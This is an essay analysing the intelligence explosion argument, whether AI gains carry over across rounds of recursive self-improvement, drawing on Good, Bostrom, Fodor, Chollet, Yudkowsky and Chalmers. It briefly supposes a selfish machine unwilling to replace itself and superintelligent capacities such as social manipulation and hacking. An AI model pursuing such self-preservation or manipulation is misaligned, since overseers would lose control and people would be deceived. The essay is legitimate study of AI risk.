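# Does the intelligence that does AI research carry over to each round of self-improvement?

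## The intelligence explosion argument and what it assumes about intelligence

An intelligence explosion is a run of ever faster gains in machine intelligence caused by recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make better ones again, with or without people involved. Each step from a system to its improved successor is a round. Since the late 1950s, mathematicians, philosophers and economists have argued over whether such rounds would reinforce one another or gradually stop producing gains.

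For most of that time the subject was a thought experiment, but it is less of one now. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists cases in which AI has already contributed to AI research by finding better ways to train neural networks, designing a more efficient method of multiplying matrices, writing code for new systems, and running experiments to improve existing ones. Leading AI companies talk of having each system do more and more of the work of designing the next. Whether that would end in an intelligence explosion depends partly on an assumption about intelligence that is easy to miss, because the main versions of the argument build it into a definition or an equation.

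### Good's argument

The mathematician Irving John Good gives the classic statement of the argument in a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.

1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so the machine far surpasses people at that too.
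3. It could therefore design machines better than any that people can design.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Hence Good's remark that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

As Ord points out, the last step is implicitly repeated. The first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the one before at intellectual work, including AI research. The definition covers only the first of these rounds. A machine that surpasses people at everything surpasses them at design, but the machine it designs won't necessarily be a better designer than it is. The new machine might be a better chemist or translator and no better at designing machines. If "better" means better at every intellectual activity, the explosion looks much more secure,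 but the argument then also requires that good designers can keep producing machines that improve in every area.

Two earlier versions of the argument start from a less capable machine. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) asked only for a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million. People could use it to design a better one, and an explosion would then "clearly" occur. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it its own construction, and then asking it to design a larger and far more economical one. By "explosive" he meant progress far faster than in any science before. He recognized that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself, but thought people could then let it improve itself, for example by growing larger. He also allowed that machine intelligence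 might have a ceiling, though he thought there probably was none. Neither paper discusses a machine that becomes more intelligent without becoming better at designing machines.

### Bostrom's rate equation

Half a century later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), recast the argument as a question about speed. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his model in one line:

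rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter by applying effort. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes this as dI/dt = O/R and spells out, in a form adapted from Bostrom's own, what makes it explosive. Some of the effort comes from outside, from a team of researchers, say; call that β. The rest comes from the system itself, in proportion to its intelligence; call that αI. If recalcitrance stays at some constant k, then

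dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

and intelligence grows exponentially. The larger I is, the faster I rises.

Bostrom calls the point at which the system's own contribution becomes the main driver of its improvement the crossover. Progress speeds up before the crossover because success attracts money and attention, and afterwards because each improvement makes the system better at improving itself. He also expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall once machines reached human level, since a project could buy more hardware and a machine that reads fast could absorb the internet. He concluded that going from human level to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades. The summary's author lays out the case in ten steps and does not think it holds. A commenter on the summary objects that a project would probably have used up the cheap hardware and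 ready-made text before reaching human level.

That dispute is about the denominator. The assumption about intelligence is in the numerator, where I, the quantity being raised, also drives its own increase. Bostrom justifies this on the ground that smarter machines can improve their own intelligence more than less smart ones can. The equation takes this natural belief as an input, so it can't be evidence for it. The belief is also hard to check because there are no units to measure it in. Benthall notes that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way, and a forum post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, complains that the book defines optimization power only through the equation in which it appears. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, Fodor considers Bostrom's treatment of the nature of intelligence the biggest problem with his argument. David Chalmers's 2010 version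 of the argument tries to do without a general notion of intelligence.

Bostrom does draw finer distinctions elsewhere in the book. According to Benthall, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers", and intelligence amplification is only one of them, alongside strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. If a machine can have these in different amounts, then using a single I in the equation needs some defence. Benthall concludes that only the abilities that help improve intelligence matter for an explosion. Even large gains in social manipulation would count only so far as they helped to build the next machine.

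### The chain from one system to the next

It helps to split intelligence into three quantities. *General capability* is how well a system does across a broad range of intellectual tasks. *Research ability* is how well it does the tasks that make up AI research, such as writing code, choosing experiments and interpreting results. *Improving ability* is how much better it makes its successor in one round, given a fixed amount of compute (the processing power of the chips available), time and human help.

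A chess club can illustrate the difference between general capability, research ability and improving ability. A member who is quick with figures, languages and argument has the equivalent of general capability. She may also be good at analysing games and finding the flaw in an opening, which corresponds to research ability. Improving ability corresponds to how much stronger she makes a pupil over a season, given the same hours of lessons and the same books. Many fine players are poor coaches. If the club wants each pupil to coach the next one, a coach might produce pupils who win tournaments but can't explain their moves, and the second generation of pupils would then learn no faster than the first.

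Good had noticed something similar in one of the best breast-stroke swimmers at his old school, an exceptionally intelligent boy who could not put into words what he did in the water. He told the story in the same 1959 lecture that he ended by predicting the explosion, but he used it to distinguish understanding from merely behaving correctly.

With these terms, one turn of the loop has four links:

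1. General capability gives research ability.
2. Research ability gives improving ability.
3. The successor gains in some abilities.
4. Those gains are the ones that the next round needs.

The *carry-over assumption* is the claim that what one round raises is also what the next round needs.

In its simplest form, the assumption is the fourth link. When the gain is in general capability, which is how people usually describe progress in AI, the assumption also includes the first two links. A general gain helps the next round only if it makes the system a better researcher and the better researcher then produces better successors. The assumption does not include the remaining link, that the successor gains anything at all.

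*Superintelligence 6* gives an example in which a large improvement to a product barely increases the ability to make the next one. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's own staff search for things too, so the company gets better at making improvements. But if they spend about 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast as it otherwise would. The paper uses this example to show how far an ordinary company is from crossover.

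A small change to Bostrom's equation gives the general case. Write M for improving ability and let M, not I, stand for what the system puts into its own improvement:

dI/dt = (αM + β) / k

If M rises in proportion to I, this is the old equation and growth is exponential. If M stays fixed, the right-hand side is constant and intelligence grows linearly, even though recalcitrance hasn't risen. With both quantities starting at 1, no outside help, and each round adding a tenth of M to I, after fifty rounds I is about 117 if M keeps pace with it, about 12 if M grows as the square root of I, and 6 if M never changes. The assumption may therefore be partly true, and how closely improving ability follows general capability makes a large difference to the result.

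### What a round can change

Most writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean something broader than a program rewriting its own source code. Ord applies the term whether people still do nearly all the work or AI does all of it, whether a system edits its own files or builds an entirely new system, and whether the process fizzles out or explodes.

A round of self-improvement may change a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), its training method or its training data. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, think it plausible that AI systems are already improving their successors' training data. A round may instead leave the model unchanged and improve its *harness*, which is the code, tools and prompts around a model that let it act as an agent, for instance by running commands and reading the output. Davidson, Hadshar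 and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, write that AI could also improve chip design and eventually chip manufacture.

These routes need not carry over equally well. A harness that makes an agent better at running experiments helps directly in the next round, while one that makes it better at booking flights does not. When people help a lot, a string of successful rounds is weak evidence that the system has become better at improving itself, because people can supply whatever it lacks.

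Researchers in this field often measure AI systems with benchmarks and time horizons. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. A *time horizon* is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. At that rate, a model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Both usually measure how well a system does the tasks it is given. To measure its improving ability, someone would have to let it build a successor and see how good the successor is.

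### Diminishing returns and shortage of compute

Two well-known objections to the intelligence explosion describe obstacles that could each stop it even if intelligence were a single quantity. They are therefore separate from doubts about carry-over, although they look similar.

One is diminishing returns: each further gain costs more research than the last. Benthall shows the effect by letting recalcitrance rise with intelligence, in the same linear way as effort does:

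dI/dt = (αₒI + βₒ) / (αᵣI + βᵣ)

As I grows, the right-hand side approaches the constant αₒ/αᵣ, so growth slows from exponential to linear. Carry-over is perfect here, since the same I does the research and receives the gain. Growth slows because the system has already made the easier improvements and has to search harder for the rest. Benthall's claim that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance is too strong. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expected it for several routes to greater intelligence, such as better public health and diet. Still, the argument requires that recalcitrance not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.

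How steep the returns are is an empirical question. Davidson and colleagues ask whether doubling the research input more than doubles the output. For AI software, they cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of cognitive input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%. The range includes values above and below the threshold of 1, so the question remains largely open. Benthall argues more confidently that a system trying to predict its environment soon runs out of ways to improve by changing its own algorithms, because its accuracy can't exceed that of a perfect calculation and its hardware limits its speed. These limits matter only if they are close, and Davidson and colleagues estimate that software could still deliver gains equivalent to about 13 orders of magnitude more compute before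 reaching its physical limits.

The other objection is that compute may be too scarce. A system could be able to produce a better researcher than itself but have too few chips to test its ideas or train the successor. Recent progress has depended heavily on hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it) grows roughly tenfold a year, with factors of about 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from more spending on it and 3 from better algorithms. Research by AI could speed up algorithmic progress fairly directly, but new chips take longer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading model takes about three months, while building a chip factory takes years.

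These limits and a failure of carry-over can both slow AI progress in the same way, so we couldn't tell from a slowdown alone which had happened. Ord explains that many models of the explosion make the rate of progress proportional to capability raised to some power r. Growth is exponential when r is exactly 1 and slower when r is below 1. An r of one half gives quadratic growth, which could mean that ideas are getting harder to find. It could equally mean that ideas are as easy to find as ever, but the ability to improve AI grows only as the square root of general capability, as in the fifty-round example above.

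## Whether the argument uses the word intelligence in two senses

In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), James Fodor accuses Bostrom of equivocation, which is when an argument looks valid only because a word changes meaning partway through. Fodor finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book and thinks the case for an intelligence explosion depends on switching between two of them.

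### Fodor's three senses

- *Breadth*: being able to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do.
- *Quantity*: a measurable amount of general mental effectiveness, along a single dimension, rather like IQ.
- *Planning*: skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

A person can be intelligent in one sense but not in another. IQ tests mostly measure mathematical, spatial and verbal memory and reasoning, and someone can be brilliant at those while planning badly. Planning is also only one of the many abilities that a broad sense of intelligence covers.

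Bostrom argues that a machine more intelligent than humans would be better at building AI, because building AI is one of the things human minds do. In this step, intelligence means breadth of ability. He then derives exponential growth from his rate equation, which requires intelligence to be a measurable quantity.

Fodor concludes that Bostrom faces a dilemma. If intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, there is no single variable to put into the rate equation, and a machine might have to improve dozens of skills in the right balance to become a better designer. If intelligence is a single quantity, the equation makes sense, but we can easily imagine a machine that has a lot of it, reasons abstractly and passes IQ tests, yet has no talent for designing AI.

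He finds the same sliding elsewhere in the book. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to acquire all six of his cognitive superpowers, which is reasonable only if it already has breadth. Bostrom also holds that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips. Fodor finds this plausible for a machine that only plans well, but not for one that can also reflect on moral dilemmas and question its own desires. He rates how likely each outcome would be under each meaning:

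| Outcome | Breadth | Quantity | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid rise to superintelligence | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes every outcome likely, and Fodor considers this fatal to the argument. He admits that the ratings are vague and subjective, and at least one looks too generous to Bostrom. Fodor himself says that a machine with a lot of the single quantity might be bad at AI design, so it isn't clear why a rapid rise would be likely in that column. The rows about goals are the easiest to dispute because, as one commenter pointed out, plenty of very learned and socially skilled people have held appalling aims and kept them. But those rows don't affect whether an explosion would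 happen.

### Better at every task, including improvement

In one reply, a commenter argues that breadth of ability alone is enough for an intelligence explosion. Suppose an AI is better than humans at every cognitive task. Improving an ability is also a cognitive task, so the AI is better than humans at improving any given ability, and at improving its ability to improve it. The commenter concludes that the AI could build a machine better than itself.

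Fodor grants that such an AI would be a better designer than any human. But he denies that exponential growth follows, because a system's level of ability may have little to do with how well it can improve that ability. Skill at designing a chess program, for example, might be unrelated to skill at playing chess. He adds that his examples are probably not fundamental enough to settle the matter.

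The reply can be followed one round at a time, with a first machine, A, that builds B, which in turn builds C. A is better than people at everything by stipulation, so it can build something better than people can. People built A, so B should be better than A in at least some respect. This step holds if A surpasses the whole project that built it. Good's definition requires only that A surpass any one person, however clever, and no one person builds a leading AI system.

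The problem first arises with C, for the same reason as in Good's argument. The story compares A only with people, so B needn't be a better designer than A, and C may then be no better than B.

A could try to make B a better designer, which is one more cognitive task that A does better than people. But it is possible to be the best in the world at a task and still make hardly any progress on it. The best weather forecaster alive can't predict the weather on a given day next year.

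Even if every machine is a better designer than the last, an explosion doesn't necessarily follow. If design ability starts at 1 and the gains are a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, each machine improves on its predecessor but none ever reaches 2. The reply establishes a first round of improvement, perhaps a good one. For later rounds, we also need the carry-over assumption and some reason to think the gains don't shrink.

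### Several abilities at once

Other commenters accept that intelligence is many things but deny that this matters. One says it is irrelevant whether intelligence is a single quantity, because an AI could improve several variables at once. Another suggests that abilities could reinforce each other, as they may have done in human evolution, and notes that runaway growth is mathematically possible with several linked quantities, just as it is with one.

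Fodor concedes the possibility but says that Bostrom doesn't argue for it, and that dozens of abilities could just as easily hold each other back. He also thinks there is good reason to doubt that a few general factors lie behind most problem-solving, because human intelligence doesn't seem to him to work that way and progress in AI had come from many separate techniques for particular tasks.

He was right about the burden of proof, but his claim about AI history is less convincing now that a single language model does many things that used to need separate programs. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* argues that intelligence is a useful concept in the same way that strength is. People's verbal and mathematical scores correlate at 0.72, close to the 0.76 correlation between the grip strength of their two hands. GPT-4 also beat GPT-3 on both the verbal and mathematical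 halves of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. If abilities generally rise together, then moving from intelligence as breadth to intelligence as a quantity is a fair simplification.

The comparison with strength also shows a limit of the correlation. If we know that one person is stronger than another, we can predict how they would do at many different lifts, but we wouldn't infer that the stronger person is better at making other people strong.

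### Whether there is anything general to improve

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the inference in 2011 with a parody in which someone discovers a general theory of *betterness*. They use it to make things better, including their own means of making things better, and a "betterness explosion" follows. Hardly anyone would believe this, although it has the same form as the argument about intelligence. Hanson thought that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much like one of betterness. Such a theory might exist, but it was unlikely to add great power.

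Critics replied that the comparison was unfair. They argued that what makes a better cup of tea has nothing to do with what makes a better car, whereas many kinds of thinking could well share some mechanisms, and improving those would improve thinking in general. An engineer might also find such improvements by trial and error, without a grand theory. These are good reasons to think that intelligence differs from betterness, but they show only that a general mechanism is possible. The parody is still a good objection to inferring an explosion from the word "intelligence" alone, because "better" is also a meaningful word and doesn't imply an explosion.

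François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, went further in a 2017 essay and denied that general intelligence exists. He argued that intelligence is always tied to a body, an environment and a set of problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialized for being human, so a human brain placed in an octopus might not survive for more than a few days. He concluded that you can't raise a system's intelligence indefinitely by tuning its brain alone, any more than you can speed up a factory by running the conveyor belt faster. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance when averaged over all possible problems.

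Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In response to the theorem, he argues that most of "all possible problems" have no pattern at all, while the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with ways of predicting flips of a coin that may be biased.

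One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives

chance of heads next = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the fixed predictor does better at first, and Laplace's rule catches up after a couple of hundred flips. If it lands heads 7% of the time, the fixed predictor stays wrong, while Laplace's rule soon gets close. But if the coin repeats heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person spots the pattern and predicts nearly every flip. Each predictor handles a wider range of coins than the one before. So one method can be more general than another in a world with patterns, whatever the theorem implies about worlds without them.

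This is a convincing answer to the theorem, but it doesn't bear on carry-over. Laplace's rule is more general than the fixed predictor, but neither can design a predictor. Yudkowsky's favourite example, AlphaGo Zero, has the same limitation. This program learned to play the board game Go far better than any human in three days of games against itself. Within Go, carry-over worked very well, because a stronger player provides stronger opposition and better games to learn from. But the program got no better at designing Go programs. People had written its learning procedure, and playing didn't change it. Yudkowsky writes that nothing he would call a self-improving "seed AI" was involved.

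He also asks why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't rule out the enormous gap between humans and chimpanzees. That is a fair question for someone who denies that one mind can be generally more capable than another. The gap is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because chimpanzees did not design humans. Evolution produced the improvement, and it didn't become more intelligent in the process.

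Chollet is more persuasive about who builds AI. He argues that no person can build a machine more intelligent than themselves. It takes a whole civilization, with its books, computers and accumulated science, and a future AI won't be able to do it alone either. This is again the gap in Good's definition, since a machine could outperform any one person without outperforming the whole project. Yudkowsky replies that groups are bad at combining their members' intelligence. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of players who coordinated online under four strong masters. An AI with a larger and faster mind, direct access to its own tools and a talent for programming might similarly outdo civilization at building AI. One chess game is weak evidence about a research industry that has to run experiments, but it is a reason not to assume that a large group always beats a single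 mind.

Chollet also claims that bottlenecks stop any complex system from growing exponentially. Yudkowsky points to world GDP, which has grown exponentially even though it depends on many inputs. Each necessary input must have kept up, or the economy must have found a way around it. World GDP is probably the best example to support the commenters who told Fodor that many variables can grow together.

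### Whether Bostrom needs a single scale

GDP can be one number because prices let us add the value of bread to the value of software. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that mental abilities have no equivalent of prices. To score general intelligence, they say, you would have to list all the types of task, decide how much each matters and combine the results. One formula might give a system 3.56, and another, about as plausible, a very different score. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that is superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, with surprising errors even where it excels. They conclude that if we can't rank such systems from less to more intelligent, then intelligence can't be what grows exponentially.

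Some of Bostrom's defenders answer that his argument never needed a single dimension, and at least one recalls the book saying so outright. His definition supports them, because it says that a superintelligence greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest, and a system that is better in every domain ranks higher however you weight the domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, as evidence of a linear scale, a passage where Bostrom puts the AI of 2014 far below the human level "on any reasonable metric". That phrase can also mean that the choice of metric makes no difference when the gap is wide enough.

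So Bostrom can define superintelligence without a single scale of intelligence, but the rate equation needs one, because dI/dt is the rate of change of a number. Even a complete ranking of systems would not be enough. Suppose four systems are released a year apart, each more intelligent than the last. We could score them 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 4, 8. Both sets of scores fit the ranking, but growth is linear on the first and exponential on the second. To call the growth exponential, we need units in which "twice as intelligent" means something, and nobody has supplied them.

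### Choosing one narrow meaning

A writer can avoid equivocation by using one narrow meaning throughout. Benthall chooses prediction, which is close to Fodor's planning sense. He proposes that becoming more intelligent in any domain, including self-improvement, partly means getting better at making predictions in that domain. If prediction is very hard to improve, a system can't undergo an intelligence explosion on its own.

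He treats prediction as Bayesian inference:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H|D), the probability of a hypothesis H given the data D, depends on how well the hypothesis predicted the data and on the *prior*, P(H), which is how probable the hypothesis was before the data was seen. A system could therefore improve its calculation, its speed, its prior or its data. Calculation and speed have ceilings. Benthall thinks a system cannot intelligently improve its prior, because everything it learns comes from data, and a change made without data would be a guess. Data has no known ceiling, but the system has to interact with the world to collect it. He concludes that a self-improving system would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that its surroundings determine how hard those are to get.

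Benthall's argument is easier to check than Bostrom's because it uses "intelligence" in only one sense. Its weak point is the prior. Suppose an AI researcher tries ten designs for a neural network and keeps the one that learns fastest. The next system then starts with something much like a better prior. Benthall could answer that the researcher learned this from data. But then AI research is itself a way of collecting data, and it is the route to improvement that the intelligence explosion argument relies on. A machine with enough computers could run many such experiments entirely on them. Benthall accepts that his argument is not decisive.

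Others in the debate use "intelligence" to mean the ability to do AI research and write AI programs. David Chalmers's version, built on a capacity that can amplify itself, has a similar aim. Defining intelligence as research ability removes half of Fodor's dilemma, because a highly intelligent machine that is useless at building AI becomes a contradiction in terms. It also means that each round of research supports the next, since AI research raises intelligence and intelligence in this sense is what further AI research needs. The definition also avoids the need to compare chemistry with poetry on one scale.

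The definition doesn't guarantee that a round of research raises research ability. A year of AI research might produce a system that is better at writing legal contracts but no better at research. "Ability to do AI research" could also mean either research ability or improving ability, and the loop closes completely only if it means the second.

The larger problem is that getting better at AI research doesn't by itself imply getting better at anything else. After ten successful rounds, the machine might be extremely good at training neural networks and no better than before at strategy, persuasion or biology. Good's conclusion that human intelligence would be left far behind, and Bostrom's about the superpowers, concern a broad range of abilities. The machine might supply the missing abilities by building other AI systems, such as an excellent biologist. But that would work only if skill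 at AI research helped in building every kind of AI, and the biologist may need years of laboratory data that AI research can't provide.

### What survives of the charge

The complaint about Bostrom's wording is easier to answer, because he could write "breadth" in one chapter and "planning" in another and most of the book would still hold. The strongest form of the objection is that an intelligence explosion requires a single property that is both broad enough for a machine with more of it to outdo people at everything and specific enough to determine how much better the next machine will be. Treating breadth and the ability to improve machines as the same property assumes that intelligence carries over to each round of self-improvement, and a definition can't provide evidence for that assumption.

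The charge doesn't show that an explosion is impossible, or even unlikely. Fodor calls broad improvement "highly unlikely", but that claim would need separate evidence that the relevant abilities are largely independent or interfere with each other, and his post offers only a quick reading of human psychology and of AI up to 2018. The argument for the first round still holds, since a machine better than the whole field at AI research would speed that research up whatever we call its talent. An explosion confined to AI research also remains possible, and it could matter a great deal even if the resulting machines were ordinary at everything else.

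## Chalmers's version of the argument without a general notion of intelligence

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives two versions of the intelligence explosion argument. One uses a general notion of intelligence, as Good and Bostrom do. The other replaces it with two narrower capacities, one used to build the next machine and one that we care about for other reasons. This largely answers Fodor's charge of equivocation, since the term for each capacity can keep the same meaning throughout the argument.

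### From AI to AI++

Chalmers uses three terms:

- *AI* is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- *AI++* is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
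4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also has the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to continue.

For premise 1, he argues that the brain is a machine that people could eventually emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Premise 2 depends on people making AI by a method they can easily improve. Programming and machine learning are probably methods of this kind. Biological reproduction and brain copying aren't, because getting better at reproduction doesn't produce cleverer babies, and copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it cleverer. Premise 3 is Good's loop, which depends on the carry-over assumption.

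### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers calls the first AI+ AI₁ and whoever built it AI₀. AI₁ builds AI₂, which builds AI₃, and so on. He writes δ for the difference in intelligence between AI₀ and AI₁. Under premise 3, every later system is more intelligent than its maker by at least δ. He bases this premise on the *proportionality thesis*, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

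The thesis combines two claims. One is carry-over: a more intelligent system is a better designer. The other is that a given improvement in intelligence goes on buying as much improvement in the next system, however far the process has gone. Chalmers lists three ways in which the thesis could fail:

- There may be an upper limit to intelligence.
- There may be diminishing returns, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.
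- Intelligence may not correlate well with design capacity, so that more intelligent systems need not be better designers.

Of the three, only the poor correlation between intelligence and design ability is a failure of carry-over. Chalmers says he will return to all three, but when he does, he discusses limits, diminishing returns and the possibility that humans can't build anything more intelligent than themselves. He doesn't separately discuss whether an intelligent system might be a poor designer. He thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious of the obstacles he discusses, though he expects a 10% gain to bring breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%.

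The journal that published the paper later ran 26 responses to it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers (2012) called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

### Capacities G and H

Chalmers's version without a general notion of intelligence needs only cognitive capacities, which are specific abilities that we can compare between systems. One capacity, G, has to be *self-amplifying*, meaning that an increase in G goes along with a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is any capacity that we care about and that rises when G rises far enough. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some particular reasoning ability. In the original argument, intelligence was both G and H.

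To make this exact, let G(x) be a positive number for how much of the capacity system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest G of any system that x could create. Then G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold. We must be able to create something with more G than we have:

G′(us) > G(us)

And for any two systems a and b in the line that we start, where a has more G than b,

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

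So if one system has 10% more G than another, it can create systems with at least 10% more G than the other can. The condition on H is much weaker. For any level of H, there must be some level of G that guarantees it. H can grow much more slowly than G, as long as it has no upper limit.

### The induction, round by round

The argument now works by mathematical induction:

1. Let AI₀ be us. We can create AI₁, which has more G than we do. Let δ now stand for the ratio G(AI₁) / G(AI₀), say 1.1.
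2. AI₁ has δ times our G, so the best system it can create has at least δ times the G of the best that we can create: G′(AI₁) ≥ δ × G′(AI₀).
3. We created AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). AI₁ can therefore create an AI₂ with G(AI₂) ≥ δ × G(AI₁).
4. The same reasoning applies to AI₂, then to AI₃, and so on. After n rounds, G(AIₙ) ≥ δⁿ × G(AI₀).
5. Because δ is greater than 1, G eventually passes any level, and enough G guarantees any level of H.

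The condition G′(us) > G(us) has to hold only at the start, and a successful first round confirms only that condition. Other conditions have to hold at every round. The inequality must be true of each new system and its maker, and each system must actually build its successor. If the inequality is true only of a certain type of system, such as some family of neural networks, each system must also be able to create another of that type.

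Chalmers doesn't need the inequality to hold forever, but he does need it to hold for many rounds in a row. If AI++ requires a hundredfold increase in G, and each round adds 10%, then 49 rounds are enough. If a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, it takes 73 rounds.

The definition of G′ also sets no limit on the resources a system may use. Chalmers counts a shortage of resources as a defeater, and admits that the line between a blocked capacity and a missing one is blurry. Suppose AI₅ could build a better successor only with a hundred times as many chips as AI₄ needed. A defender could say that AI₅ has the capacity but lacks the chips, and with replies like this, almost no disappointing result would count against the premise. The definition of improving ability avoids this problem by holding resources fixed.

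### Steady gains and shrinking gains

The table shows G over successive generations, starting from 1. In one column, G grows by 10% each generation. In another, the gain starts at 10% and halves each generation. The middle column adds a constant 0.1 each generation.

| Rounds | 10% every round | 0.1 every round | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.100 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.155 |
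| 3 | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.184 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.50 | 1.206 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.00 | 1.213 |
| 50 | 117 | 6.00 | 1.214 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 11.00 | 1.214 |

The halving column levels off because 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... never adds up to more than 20, and compounding raises the total only to about 21.4%. The inequality fails immediately. AI₁ has 1.1 times the G of AI₀, but its best successor has only 1.155 / 1.1 = 1.05 times the G of the best system AI₀ could build. Someone watching the first few rounds would still see only successes, because every system in the column is better than its maker and can build something better than itself.

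The AI researcher Drew McDermott raised this case against the original argument, pointing out that a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked a definition, since the argument stipulates a minimum gain of δ at every round. This is a fair answer to the charge that the logic is invalid, but stipulating a minimum doesn't ensure that machines would meet it. The claim that they would is the proportionality thesis again, as Chalmers accepts.

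A minimum gain doesn't guarantee an explosion either. If δ is a difference, as in the first version of the argument, the middle column meets this minimum. G then takes 990 rounds to reach 100, compared with 49 when the gain is 10% each time. Such growth eventually leads to AI++, but each round has to be extremely quick for AI++ to arrive "soon after". To account for speed, Chalmers adds a separate premise that the later systems will run on much faster hardware than our brains. The restatement with G is stronger because it uses ratios.

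Chalmers treats the halving sequence as a case of diminishing returns, but imperfect carry-over could produce the same numbers. This would happen if each percentage gain in general capability raised design ability by half that percentage, and the next gain in capability equalled the rise in design ability.

### Whether any capacity amplifies itself

Chalmers can define G as self-amplifying, but whether anything fits the definition is an empirical question. He thinks it "not unreasonable" that better programming systems would in turn create better ones. That is plausible for a round or two, but the definition also requires proportionate improvement each time, and he gives no measurements of that.

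Teaching shows how a promising candidate can fail. In his reply, Chalmers describes a parallel to Good's argument that a teacher in the audience suggested at a discussion in Berkeley. Suppose we train a superteacher who surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is one kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers doubts that we could train a superteacher. He also doubts proportionality, because a teacher who is 10% better than another won't necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. The capacity of the human brain may also limit how far pupils can go.

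The doubt about pupils is mainly about carry-over, while the limit on brains is a ceiling that would matter even if carry-over were perfect. AI design may avoid the ceiling, because a designer can give the next machine a larger network or a new architecture, whereas a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has. It's less clear that AI design avoids the problem with pupils. Chalmers says only that a defender of the intelligence explosion "can argue" that AI design differs from teaching.

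The problem of units also remains when the argument leaves out intelligence. Chalmers's inequality compares ratios of G, so a ranking of systems still isn't enough to test it. You could make G pass the test by relabelling the halving column 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on, without improving any of the machines.

### Whether H keeps up with G

G might grow explosively while the abilities we care about lag behind, which Chalmers calls a correlation obstacle. The loop would still run, because it depends only on G, so this isn't a failure of carry-over.

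Chalmers lists capacities that people might care about, including doing science, making weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. Most of these don't amplify themselves, so they can grow explosively only if they are linked to a capacity that does. He finds such a link more plausible for science than for happiness, and warns that abilities that go together in humans need not go together in machines. Whether they go together in current AI systems is a statistical question.

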